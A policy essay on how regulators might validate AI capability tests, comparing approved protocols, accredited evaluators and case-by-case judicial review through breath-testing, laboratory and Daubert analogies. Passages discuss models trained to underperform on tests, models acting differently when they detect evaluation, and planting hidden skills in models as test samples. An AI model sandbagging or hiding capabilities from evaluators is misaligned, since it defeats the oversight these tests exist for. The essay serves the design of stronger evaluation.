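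The British rule allows only listed methods, while the European rule treats the list as a safe route and allows other methods too. The European rule seems better suited to a developer that wants to show compliance, because the developer bears the risk of using an unusual method. When a test result triggers a duty, the British rule makes more sense, since a free choice of method would again let developers pick the test that favors them.

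### An AI protocol on the same model

The table sets out how an authority could adapt each part of the breath-test system.

| Breath testing | An AI evaluation protocol |
|---|---|
| The approval names the device, gas system and software version | The approval names the version of the tasks, the tools, the scoring code and any AI model used as a judge |
| Police forces try the instrument before laboratory tests | Two or more evaluators run the protocol on the same model and compare results |
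| A laboratory measures gases of known strength | A laboratory runs the protocol on models that others have already studied closely |
| Tests of chemical and physical interference | Changes that should not matter, such as a different server or reworded instructions |
| Calibration checks before and after each suspect | A script that should succeed and another that should fail, run before and after each model |
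| Two breaths that must agree | Two batches of runs that must agree |
| The instrument stops working if its service is overdue | The software issues no valid report if a check is missing |
| The manufacturer deposits its source code | The protocol's author deposits the code and the secret test items |

Someone other than the protocol's author would have to run the laboratory stage. AISI built Zero Energy, so a measurement institute in another country would judge it better. The calibration check might also have caught the misconfigured router in that test, because a script that tried to reach the protected services from outside would have succeeded when it should have failed. But unlike a breath instrument, which has only one reading to check, the test would have required its designers to think of that route in advance.

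Requiring two results to agree is harder for AI because success is partly a matter of chance. If a model's true success rate is 50% and an evaluator runs two batches of 12, the batches will differ by three or more successes about 31% of the time by chance alone. Keeping 95% of such pairs within 15 percentage points takes about 85 runs per batch. At $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, each batch would cost roughly $14,000. That is cheap for a large developer, which suggests that a legal protocol should require far more than 12 runs.

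The authority would also have to say which batch's result counts. In breath testing, using the lower reading protects the driver from wrongful conviction, and the lower result would also suit a penalty against a developer. For a light duty, such as a report to the regulator, using the higher result would be safer.

A list of approved protocols needs a way to add better methods. The Home Office's guide allows equivalent standards, and even innovative products that cannot meet a recognised standard, if they are as safe and as fit for purpose. An AI developer or evaluator could similarly apply to have a new protocol listed. It would submit a written method and pay for a laboratory chosen by the authority to run the listed and proposed protocols on the same models. Most of those models should come from other developers, since an applicant could otherwise design a method that avoids its own models'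 weaknesses.

The two methods should agree most closely near the pass mark. If the legal threshold is a 20% success rate, a method that consistently gives results five points too low could still qualify with a pass mark of 15%, but a method that is right on average could not qualify if it often scored a model with a true success rate of 25% below the pass mark. Each approval should cover only one listed protocol, because a change of method, such as a larger budget, affects some tests far more than others.

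### How far existing guidance goes

Official guidance already covers some of the content of such a protocol. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. The draft deals with choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and covers only benchmarks that a computer can score.

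The 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft with detail that an authority could use almost unchanged. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the exact code and all settings. They should check a sample of an AI judge's scores against human judgement. They should also give each evaluation a three-part version number, where the first part changes for a significant redesign, the second for an addition or adjustment and the third for a bug fix.

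If an authority applied the *Richardson* test using this numbering, a redesign would need a new approval and a bug fix would not. But in AI testing, a bug fix can change scores more than a redesign does. Correcting Zero Energy's router, for example, might turn a network that models beat every time into one they can't enter. An authority would do better to judge a change by how much it moves the scores than by which part of the version number it alters.

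The document also points to a way to standardize a protocol without standardizing every prompt. Evaluators may tune their prompts to each model, but only on test items kept separate from those used for the final result. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning, 20–30% for the reported result, and a handful for early exploration. A legal protocol could specify this split, a minimum number of working days, and a token budget, and leave the wording of prompts to the evaluator. Each model would then be tested with comparable effort, and evaluators could still adapt their prompts to measure a new model's abilities fairly.

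Neither document gives anyone the power to approve a protocol, and the Network's leaves out much of what regulators most want to test. It excludes tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. The exclusion of agent tests would rule out Zero Energy. The document also does not cover how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results, so a regulator that wanted a pass mark would have to set its own.

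### One known quantity

Breath tests are unusually easy to check, because a technician can fill a cylinder with gas that contains 35 µg of alcohol per 100 millilitres and see whether the instrument reads 35. Nobody can make an AI model with a known amount of hacking ability, so a laboratory could establish that an AI protocol gives consistent results but would have much more trouble establishing that they are correct.

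A list can make this worse by spreading one mistake to everyone who uses it. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Meta tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users removing its safeguards, which they can do cheaply through further training. If an authority had approved that test, honest evaluators everywhere could have run it exactly as written and reached the same misleading answer.

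Kalkar and colleagues would deal with this by having evaluators verify the criteria that already have reliable measurement methods and postponing duties based on the others until methods exist. That is sensible, but it could leave the most serious risks without an approved test for years.

Parliament made it an offence to drive while unfit through drink, and a separate offence to drive with more than a set concentration of alcohol. For the second offence, the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the person was driving badly, because exceeding the limit is itself the offence. A legislature could likewise attach a duty to a score on a named protocol without claiming that the score measures danger. SB 53 already does something similar with computing power.

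This works best for light duties, because a score is easier to manipulate than a breath reading. A driver can lower the alcohol in their breath only by drinking less or waiting, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the listed tasks while leaving its other abilities intact. The Network also warns that models may behave differently when they detect a test, and test items may leak into training data. A developer has little reason to inflate a score that brings it extra duties, so a high score on an approved hacking protocol is fairly good grounds for imposing them, while a low score is much weaker grounds for lifting them.

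## The case for approving the evaluator

Some people would rather approve the evaluator than the protocol, partly because a developer can train a model to do badly on a published list of tasks but not on a test that nobody has written yet. The authority would check that an organisation is competent and honest, then leave it to choose the tasks, prompts and token budgets. Officials would accept a result because an approved organisation had signed it.

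### Why leave the method open

AI tests can quickly stop being informative. AISI built The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy to be hard for models, and models have now completed all three. Suppose a hard test stays informative for two years after it is built, and an authority needs 18 months to try it out, consult on it and approve it. The test would then be useful as a legal standard for six months.

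Other industries face a milder version of this problem. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit observed that more detailed cybersecurity certificates may expire sooner. It also pointed to aviation, where some rules state the result a company must achieve and let the company choose how to achieve it.

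Many AI products have no existing test to approve. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* collects interviews with professional AI testers and comes from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model. In it, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, describes a client that worried its in-car assistant might distract drivers. No benchmark covered that, so her team had to invent one. In *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (The Straits Times, 2026), Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, says many testers simply run public datasets or generic prompts against a client's system. He thinks proper testing has to fit the product's own tools, data and likely attackers.

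Someone has to notice when a test goes wrong. Following Zero Energy's written procedure exactly would not have revealed its misconfigured router.

Private organisations may also be better placed than governments to do this work. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues expect the private sector to play a key role where evaluations need flexible methods or repetition by several independent teams. But they add that public bodies in other industries tend to be more involved when the risks are high and the information is sensitive, as is the case with tests for engineered pathogens or attacks on infrastructure.

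### Regulatory markets and the IVO model

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a version of this view in which private bodies do most of the regulating. *Regulatory Markets* (2023, since revised) argues that AI rules have a "technical deficit" because lawmakers require systems to be fair or robust without specifying what performance would count. Toy safety rules are much more exact. In Canada, a plush toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less.

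Governments hope that industry standards bodies will supply this detail for AI. Hadfield and Clark call that "a false hope" because these bodies have responded with management procedures. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a company sets objectives for its AI, assesses its impact and keeps records, but the standard contains little about how to measure risk or how much is acceptable.

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to write the missing detail, though the gap could also be an argument for official test protocols. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, either companies or nonprofits, in each field. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators would compete for customers, but not on how far they achieve the public goals, because the government would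 hold them all to the outcomes it set.

Besides testing, a private regulator could write requirements, monitor companies and penalise them. One might inspect models before release, while another might use its own AI tools to watch for misuse afterwards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes much of its inspiration from this proposal. Its private bodies would develop technical standards, evaluations and audits, and competition between them would help society discover new ways of governing with advanced AI.

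Fathom's IVO model is less demanding. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets outcome-based safety standards, licensed expert organisations verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies choose whether to take part. Participating companies would gain a trusted signal for customers and more legal certainty. *IVOs in Action* argues that governments lack the "nimbleness, speed, and expertise" to govern AI alone, while developers often put speed ahead of safety. California's SB 813 used the IVO name but left out most of the legal certainty.

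Both models depend on the government being able to tell whether a licensed regulator is delivering the outcome. That works for common harms, such as faulty insurance decisions, because a lax regulator's customers would soon have a worse record, but it works badly for rare ones. Suppose the standard is no more than one catastrophic AI-enabled attack per century on average. A regulator ten times too lax would still have a 37% chance of ten years without an attack (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37), against 90% for one that met the standard. The government can't wait for the record to show which regulators are too lax, so it has to judge them by something it can observe earlier, such as how well they test.

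### How laboratories earn accreditation

Governments already rely on laboratories that choose many of their own methods. ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard last revised in 2017, sets out the requirements for a competent testing laboratory. A laboratory needs trained staff authorised for specific tasks, suitable premises, and equipment calibrated against recognised references. It must manage threats to its impartiality, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, and keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work.

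The standard's rules on methods matter most for AI. A laboratory that adopts a published method must first verify that it can perform the method properly. It may also modify a method or write its own, but must then validate it, for example by measuring samples of known composition, comparing the results with those of another method, or checking whether small changes in conditions alter the answer.

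A national accreditation body then sends assessors, who inspect the records and watch staff at work. In Britain that body is UKAS, which checks an organisation's technical competence and impartiality, according to the government's technology department, DSIT. Assessors normally return at least every two years, and a full reassessment follows within five.

Accreditation covers only what appears on the laboratory's schedule, which usually names the material, the property and the method, such as "drinking water, lead, mass spectrometry". Some accreditors also grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods or add similar ones without asking first. Assessors later examine how the laboratory made and tested the changes.

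A flexible scope would suit AI evaluators fairly well. An evaluator's schedule could read "language models with tools, ability to take over a simulated company network, in-house cyber ranges". The evaluator could then replace a worn-out range within days, as a California IVO could, but assessors would later examine its evidence that the new range was sound.

Inspecting an evaluator's paperwork doesn't show whether it gets the right answer, which is the purpose of proficiency testing. ISO/IEC 17043, revised in 2023, covers the organisations that run these schemes. The provider prepares samples, confirms that they are alike and won't degrade in the post, and sends them to the participating laboratories. Each laboratory reports its result without knowing the reference value, and the provider commonly scores it with the formula:

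z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X the reference value and σ the spread that the scheme allows. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 in either direction is a failure. If water contains 10 µg of lead per litre and σ is 0.8, a laboratory that reports 11.2 scores 1.5 and passes, while one that reports 12.6 scores 3.25 and fails.

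The provider may know X because it made the sample. Otherwise, it can take the value from expert laboratories or the participants' consensus.

### DNA and drug-testing laboratories

Two American schemes approve testers whose results can affect a person's liberty or job. The FBI has set quality assurance standards for DNA laboratories since 1998, and laboratories must meet them to take part in the national DNA database. The Department of Health and Human Services certifies the laboratories that test federal employees for drugs, under guidelines dating from 1988.

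| Feature | DNA laboratories | Workplace drug-testing laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Analysts need a relevant degree; the technical leader needs a master's degree and three years of forensic DNA experience | A qualified scientist takes responsibility for the laboratory |
| Inspection | An audit every year, by an outside team at least every other year | Before certification, then every six months |
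| Proficiency tests | Each analyst, twice a year | Three sets in a row to gain certification, then one every quarter |
| Blind samples | Not required | Federal agencies mix them in with employees' samples |
| Parts of the method the authority fixes | The 20 core genetic markers for the database; blanks and controls; a yearly check against a reference material; review of each case by a second qualified person | The drugs; the cut-offs; a second test by mass spectrometry to confirm a positive; calibrators and controls as at least 10% of each batch |
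| Parts left to the laboratory | Its own rules for interpreting mixed samples, once validated | Its instruments and detailed procedures |

To qualify under the drug-testing scheme, an applicant must, across three qualifying sets, identify at least 90% of the drug samples correctly and report no false positives. At least 80% of its measured concentrations must fall within 20%, or two standard deviations, of a reference group's average. A single measurement more than 50% off can cause the application to fail.

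Laboratories know when a proficiency set has arrived and can assign their best people to it, so agencies also send blind samples. Under the federal drug-testing guidelines, an agency sends blind samples equal to at least 3% of its employees' specimens, up to 400 a year. About 75% contain no drugs, 15% are positive, and 10% are made to look tampered with.

Ninety clean samples will catch a bad laboratory but may miss a mediocre one. If a laboratory wrongly reported 1% of clean samples as positive, 90 samples would reveal at least one error about 60% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). Pooling results from many agencies would make such errors easier to detect. The Department of Transportation, which relies on the same laboratories, dropped its own blind-sample requirement in 2018.

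Blind testing is also possible in crime laboratories, where cases are far more varied. Between 2015 and 2018, the Houston Forensic Science Center mixed 973 mock samples into its ordinary casework. Staff completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests.

In both schemes, the authority sets part of the method. For marijuana, the federal guidelines set a cut-off of 50 nanograms per millilitre for the first test and 15 for the confirmation. A laboratory that finds 14 on the confirmation has to report a negative, even if its chemists are certain that the drug is present. The authority decides what counts as a positive and lets the laboratory decide how to run its machines. The AI equivalent would be an authority that fixes the pass mark, the minimum budget and the minimum number of runs, and lets approved evaluators choose the tasks and prompts.

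### Singapore's programme and other early schemes

Singapore has already begun accrediting AI testers through the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). On October 14, 2026, IMDA announced the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The scheme followed a trial programme that had tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors since February 2025, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).

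The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists the criteria for accrediting testing firms. The foundation checks a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit, which covers five main risks of applications built on language models. It also considers the firm's track record, finances, staffing and commitment to doing business in Singapore, and whether its capabilities match its claimed business. The published criteria do not include a proficiency test on a system whose faults the foundation already knows.

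Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. Firms must then reapply, which lets the foundation check that they have kept up and apply any new standards. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said the firms are recognised only for specific testing competencies, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

The foundation says its accreditation does not guarantee that a system tested by an accredited firm is safe. The assessment does not cover risks that emerge later, changes made after the test, differences in how a customer deploys the system, or problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' software. The customer remains responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. A regulator would need to settle most of these points before relying on such a test, so in its present form the programme is mainly a guide for buyers.

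Singapore has also proposed an international standard for test methods, ISO/IEC 42119-8. It covers benchmarking generative AI and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents reproducible and comparable results as a main benefit. If the standard succeeds, Singapore could have approved testers using partly standardised tests, much as the American drug scheme does.

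Private schemes divide the work differently. CREST, an international cybersecurity nonprofit, now accredits firms that test the security of generative AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) accredits auditors for AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced that it had gained full accreditation after AIUC watched it audit a customer-service company. AIUC still runs the technical tests itself, including thousands of hostile prompts, while the auditor reviews the code, configuration and logs.

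UKAS has accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) to certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. That accreditation covers BSI's ability to audit how a company is run, and BSI would need separate recognition as a laboratory for testing models. BSI also offers to assess biometric AI against the EU's AI Act, but only as a pilot. The assessment helps a company prepare but has no formal regulatory effect until a government designates BSI as a notified body, as Biometric Update explains in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

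### Assurance levels, certificates and categories of work

Two approved evaluators could do very different amounts of work before signing a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference.

An AAL-1 audit is a time-limited examination of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues consider it the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for the most capable AI generally. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors would take still less on trust at these levels, and only at AAL-4 could they rule out significant deception by the company.

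A developer that wants to prove a capability is absent has a motive to hide it, so the regulator would ideally want AAL-4, which nobody can provide. Lower levels would still be enough for light regulatory duties.

Brundage and colleagues largely agree with supporters of evaluator approval about methods. They want every audit to follow a standard process but would let auditors choose the specific methods, define their own metrics and change the scope when problems come up.

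Kalkar and colleagues focus on how to establish evaluators' competence. They propose a credential for individuals, the "Certified Evaluation Professional". To earn it, evaluators would have to show that they can design an evaluation, carry it out, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. They would show this through proficiency tests, mixed into their ordinary work where feasible so that they wouldn't know which cases were tests. An outside body would accredit the issuer of the credential.

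Holders would have to renew the qualification periodically. Kalkar and colleagues mention a privacy qualification that people renew every two years. That seems long for AI testing, because someone who qualified before models could use tools would have missed most of what now matters. Singapore's 12 months looks like a better guide.

An organisation would need staff with current certificates to be designated, and its designation would cover only defined categories of work. An IVO qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess hacking ability. Where no organisation has all the necessary skills, several could work together, with one accountable for the result. Kalkar and colleagues would reduce paperwork for small evaluators. They would first require what an authority can check now, such as expertise and quality control, and require validated methods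 later.

Some proponents of certifying AI evaluators admit that neither the criteria nor the institutions for doing so exist today. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he would build accreditation first, because clients can't tell who is able to do the work.

### A proficiency test with planted capabilities

A proficiency test for AI evaluators needs models whose abilities the organiser knows in advance. Thurnherr and colleagues report that researchers have already trained models to hide specific capabilities. The same technique could produce test samples.

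Suppose a measurement institute starts with 12 copies of an open-weight model. It invents a computer protocol with a security flaw, so that no model could have learned about the flaw elsewhere and exploiting it is harmless outside the test. The institute tosses a coin for each copy. On heads, it trains the copy to exploit the flaw. On tails, it gives the copy the same amount of training on irrelevant material, so that evaluators can't identify the copies trained to exploit the flaw just by looking for signs of extra training.

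The institute then hides the skill to different depths. Some planted models use it when asked plainly. Others use it only if the evaluator gives worked examples or a large token budget, and a few only after the evaluator trains them further. The institute confirms that each hidden skill is still there by running the model many times with the right trigger.

Evaluators get the models under random names, along with the protocol's documentation, and have 20 working days to test them. They report whether each model has the skill and hand over their logs. The pass mark is 10 correct answers out of 12. Someone guessing would pass about 2% of the time, and an evaluator who has a 90% chance of being right on each model would pass about 89% of the time. A good evaluator who failed through bad luck could retake the test with new models.

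The institute should report missed skills separately from false alarms. Drug-testing rules are harshest on false positives because an innocent worker could lose a job. But overlooking a dangerous AI capability may do far more harm than raising a false alarm, so the authority might accept one false alarm and at most one miss among the less deeply hidden skills.

The test could also measure judgement. The institute could leave a loophole in one of the supplied environments, such as a machine that reveals its password on request. A careful evaluator would see in the logs that a model had succeeded without using the skill being tested, and would report the fault instead of recording a false alarm.

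Making the test blind would be harder. A developer would have to submit a planted model as if it were a real product, and evaluators of the most advanced models have so few clients that they might well recognise it. Blind tests look more practical for firms that check ordinary business applications, because those firms see many unfamiliar systems.

Passing a test with planted skills would be good evidence that an evaluator can draw out skills that a model is hiding. It would be weaker evidence about skills that arise in normal training, since planted skills may be easier to find or hidden in an artificial way.

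### Doing the wrong test well

The main objection to approving evaluators is that a competent laboratory can apply an invalid method well. An evaluator might find every planted skill and still have no good way to tell whether success on a simulated network predicts success against a real one.

Supporters can reply that ISO/IEC 17025 already requires a laboratory to validate any method it writes. But an AI evaluator has no sample of known strength with which to validate a cyber range it built, so it would mostly be checking the test against its own opinion.

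Freedom over methods also makes results hard to compare. This problem came up in Fathom's interviews, even though Fathom favours this approach. Brown warned that if every firm invents its own tests, nobody can easily compare their numbers, and Chowdhury said that every time, she helps clients define what "good" means. She would prefer to state the goals an evaluation must meet without prescribing the exact test, but two firms could meet the same goals and still disagree, as AISI and Irregular did over hardened networks.

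DNA testing has shown that many competent laboratories can make the same mistake. In 2013, NIST gave 108 crime laboratories, almost all of them American, the same data from a set of invented cases. In one case, the laboratories used their own interpretation rules to compare three suspects with a mixture of several people's DNA. The third suspect's DNA was not in the mixture, but 74 laboratories included that person as a possible contributor. NIST had made the mixture deliberately difficult, and many laboratories have since adopted better software.

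NIST knew the right answer because it had designed the mixture. For most dangerous capabilities nobody has a reference answer, so the organiser of an AI scheme would be tempted to grade participants by their agreement with one another. If NIST had done that, it would have marked the 74 laboratories as correct and failed the ones that cleared the innocent suspect.

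## The case for approving neither in advance and judging each result when it is used

An authority that approved a protocol or an evaluator today might endorse a mistake that the whole field shares, like the one 74 laboratories made with NIST's DNA mixture. Some people therefore want authorities to approve neither yet. Developers, evaluators and claimants could use any test they liked, and the regulator or court that received the result would decide whether it supported the claim.

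### What an early certificate would have frozen

On CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 benchmark of hacking skill, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around a model), and it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them with several attempts (Barnett and Thiergart, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, 2024).

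If an authority had approved the original version as a way to show that a model was safe to release, developers could have gone on submitting scores near 5% until the authority withdrew its approval. Critics would also have had to persuade the authority that a test it had approved was wrong, whereas without a certificate the developer would have had to explain why anyone should believe the 5%.

The UK government put off certifying methods for similar reasons. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three ways to improve the firms that check AI systems: certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes that firms use, or accredit the firms. DSIT chose to start with the professionals. It argued that good practice was still emerging, so certifying a process risked "inferring consensus where it does not exist" and would make it harder for firms to update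 their methods. DSIT pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost. As for accreditation, too few standards existed to accredit firms against.

DSIT thought that even a regulated professional body might be premature. A consortium chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, is doing the groundwork, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills each role needs, and map the information testers need from their clients. Certificates for individual AI auditors would probably come next.

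This argument supports delaying certification and accreditation, which DSIT expects to be useful later. DSIT was also writing about a broad market of firms that mostly check ordinary business software. A regulator that has to decide next month whether a model can take over a network can't wait for a profession to form.

### Making the developer defend its assumptions

If no test is approved in advance, a regulator needs another way to tell strong results from weak ones. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers list every assumption behind an evaluation and defend each one. Outside experts would review the defence, and the developer would publish it unless publishing it would be dangerous. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

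For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions:

- The evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause serious harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task that it stands for.
- The evaluators brought out the model's full relevant abilities.

Suppose OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy as evidence that the model couldn't take over a company's network. The assumption about the test task would be doubtful because, as Peter Haigh pointed out, the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so a model could fail there and still take over an ordinary company's network. OpenAI would also have to show that a larger token budget or better tools would not have changed the result, and AISI's research on budgets suggests that they often do.

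Developers also use tests to predict whether their next model will be safe to train. Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for this, including that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability, and that the gap between them is wide enough for someone to notice and stop training. They argue that nobody can justify either assumption today, because researchers have no good way to predict the order in which abilities arise.

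They are more hopeful about human misuse, where evaluators only have to do better than attackers. A developer can help by giving evaluators a version without safety training and letting them train it further, while the public gets monitored access. That advantage disappears when anyone can download the model, as with Kimi K3. For a model that might act on its own, evaluators would have to come close to finding the limit of its abilities, including any it was hiding.

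Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if a developer supplied no list of assumptions or if reviewers judged the justifications inadequate. Since they think many of the assumptions can't be justified yet, this would stop much of the most advanced work now. People who favour case-by-case judgement because they fear premature rules are unlikely to accept that. But the list would be useful without the halt, because a regulator could refuse to count a result whose assumptions the developer had failed to defend. Somebody would still have to choose the outside reviewers, which brings back part of the problem of approving evaluators.

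### Registering the plan

A developer that writes its defence after seeing the results knows which defence it needs. Medicine had the same problem with drug trials, and most countries now require researchers to register their methods and planned analysis beforehand. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, adapt this to AI. (The name stands for Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations.)

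Their protocol has six phases: set the goals, design the evaluation, plan the project, collect the data, analyse them, and draw conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the evaluator files the plan in a repository that records the date. At the end of the project, the evaluator files a report that explains every departure from the plan. Evaluators may change course or explore, as long as readers can see which decisions they made after filing the plan.

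Registering a test plan in advance could settle whether GPT-6 Astra scored 100% or 92% on Zero Energy, because the plan would specify whether a run cut short by a fault counts. Registration could also expose a developer that ran three tests and submitted only the best result, but the regulator would have to disregard unregistered tests and see every registration, including abandoned ones. PREP-Eval lets evaluators keep registrations private, so a version for regulatory use would need to be stricter.

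A dishonest developer could still run a test in secret and then register a plan it knew would succeed. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan. They consider their protocol most valuable when results will serve as evidence, and a poor fit for very short timelines. That is a problem because evaluators sometimes get only a few days with a model before release. Registration also can't fix a bad method. The original CyberSecEval 2 test would have produced the same 5% even if it had been perfectly registered.

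### How American courts judge expert methods

American courts have judged new scientific methods case by case for a century. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court in Washington, D.C. refused to admit the results of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure, because the method had not won "general acceptance" in its field. This requirement is simple for a judge to apply, but it keeps out sound methods that are new and lets in unsound ones whose practitioners all believe in them.

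The U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993) ended the Frye test in federal trials. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea, had caused their children's birth defects. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier data. The lower courts rejected this evidence under Frye because its methods were not generally accepted.

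The Supreme Court sent the case back and told trial judges to check for themselves whether an expert's method is valid and fits the question in dispute. It suggested five considerations, none of them decisive:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
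- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

The court illustrated fit with the phases of the moon, which can help show whether a night was dark but not, without further evidence, whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night. Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed that Frye no longer applied, but he doubted that the rules required judges to become "amateur scientists".

The approach is now part of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since December 2023, whoever offers an expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

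- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Judicature, 2024), Daniel Capra, who served the committee that drafted the amendment, explains that the rule was changed because many judges had been letting juries hear experts with thin data or badly applied methods. Those judges reasoned that jurors could decide how much weight to give the testimony. In its official note, the committee now advises judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible.

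The committee rejected a separate rule for forensic experts that would have required studies showing that the method was accurate for its intended use and proof that the witness could apply it. Members worried that the rule would overlap with Rule 702 and that "forensic" would be hard to define. They also declined to write detailed scientific standards into the note, partly because new research might overtake them. The same objection applies to AI protocols, which new research could overtake much sooner.

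State courts can apply different standards. Many lawsuits involving SB 813 audits would go to California's courts. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), those courts still require general acceptance for new scientific techniques, along with proof that the tester followed the correct procedures in the case.

### Zero Energy under the *Daubert* factors

Suppose a company sues OpenAI in federal court over a break-in, and the company's expert relies on Zero Energy. The expert could make the narrow claim that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off, can take over a network like the simulated one from inside, or the broad claim that Astra can break into a well-defended company.

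*Testing.* The narrow claim meets this factor because the runs are themselves a test, and another laboratory with a copy of the range could repeat them. The broad claim could also be tested, for instance by comparing models' results on the range with their results in authorised attacks on real networks, but success on one simulated network does not provide that comparison.

AISI published the results itself, which is weaker than peer review by outside scientists. The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted that some work is too new for a journal, so a judge would probably not exclude the evidence for lack of peer review alone.

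The evidence on error rate is partial. Eleven successes in 11 completed runs give 95% confidence that Astra's true success rate on the range is above about 76% (0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.76). That bound accounts only for chance variation between runs. Supporting the broad claim requires knowing how often a model that beats the range would fail against a real company, and no number of runs on the range can establish that.

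*Standards.* AISI's written design and clear rule for success help. But no outside standard governs tests of this kind, and the misconfigured router made the set-up depart from the design. Under the amended Rule 702, a judge could let the expert describe what Astra did inside the network but bar testimony that it broke in from outside.

Using simulated networks would probably pass the test of general acceptance, because security professionals have long trained people on them and AI evaluators commonly use them. But evaluators disagree about what success on a simulated network means for real targets, as the conflict between AISI and Irregular shows.

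The narrow claim would probably reach the jury but the broad one would probably not, and the company needs something close to the broad claim to win. A developer that offered a model's failure on a hacking test as proof of safety would do even worse on error rate, because Project Naptime found that a test could miss 95% of the flaws a model was able to exploit.

### Challenging a result from an approved method

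English courts won't review the approval of a breath-test device, although drivers can dispute their own readings. American courts have given defendants more freedom to challenge official results.

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from a state laboratory, which state law accepted as evidence, to prove that seized bags contained cocaine. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the certificates were testimony, so the defendant had a constitutional right to question the analysts. The certificates gave the result but not the tests behind it, and questioning might have revealed a careless or dishonest analyst. The dissenting judges feared that analysts would spend their days in court. The majority replied that states could require defendants to ask for the analyst before trial, as some already did. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011),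 the court added that a colleague who had neither performed nor watched a test could not testify in the analyst's place.

The equivalent witness for Zero Energy would be an engineer who set up the network or read the logs and could explain the router. A director who only signed the report might know nothing about the router. But this constitutional right belongs to defendants in criminal trials, and the penalties under SB 53 are civil. Lawmakers who want developers to be able to question an evaluator in every proceeding, including a regulator's own hearing, would need to say so in the statute.

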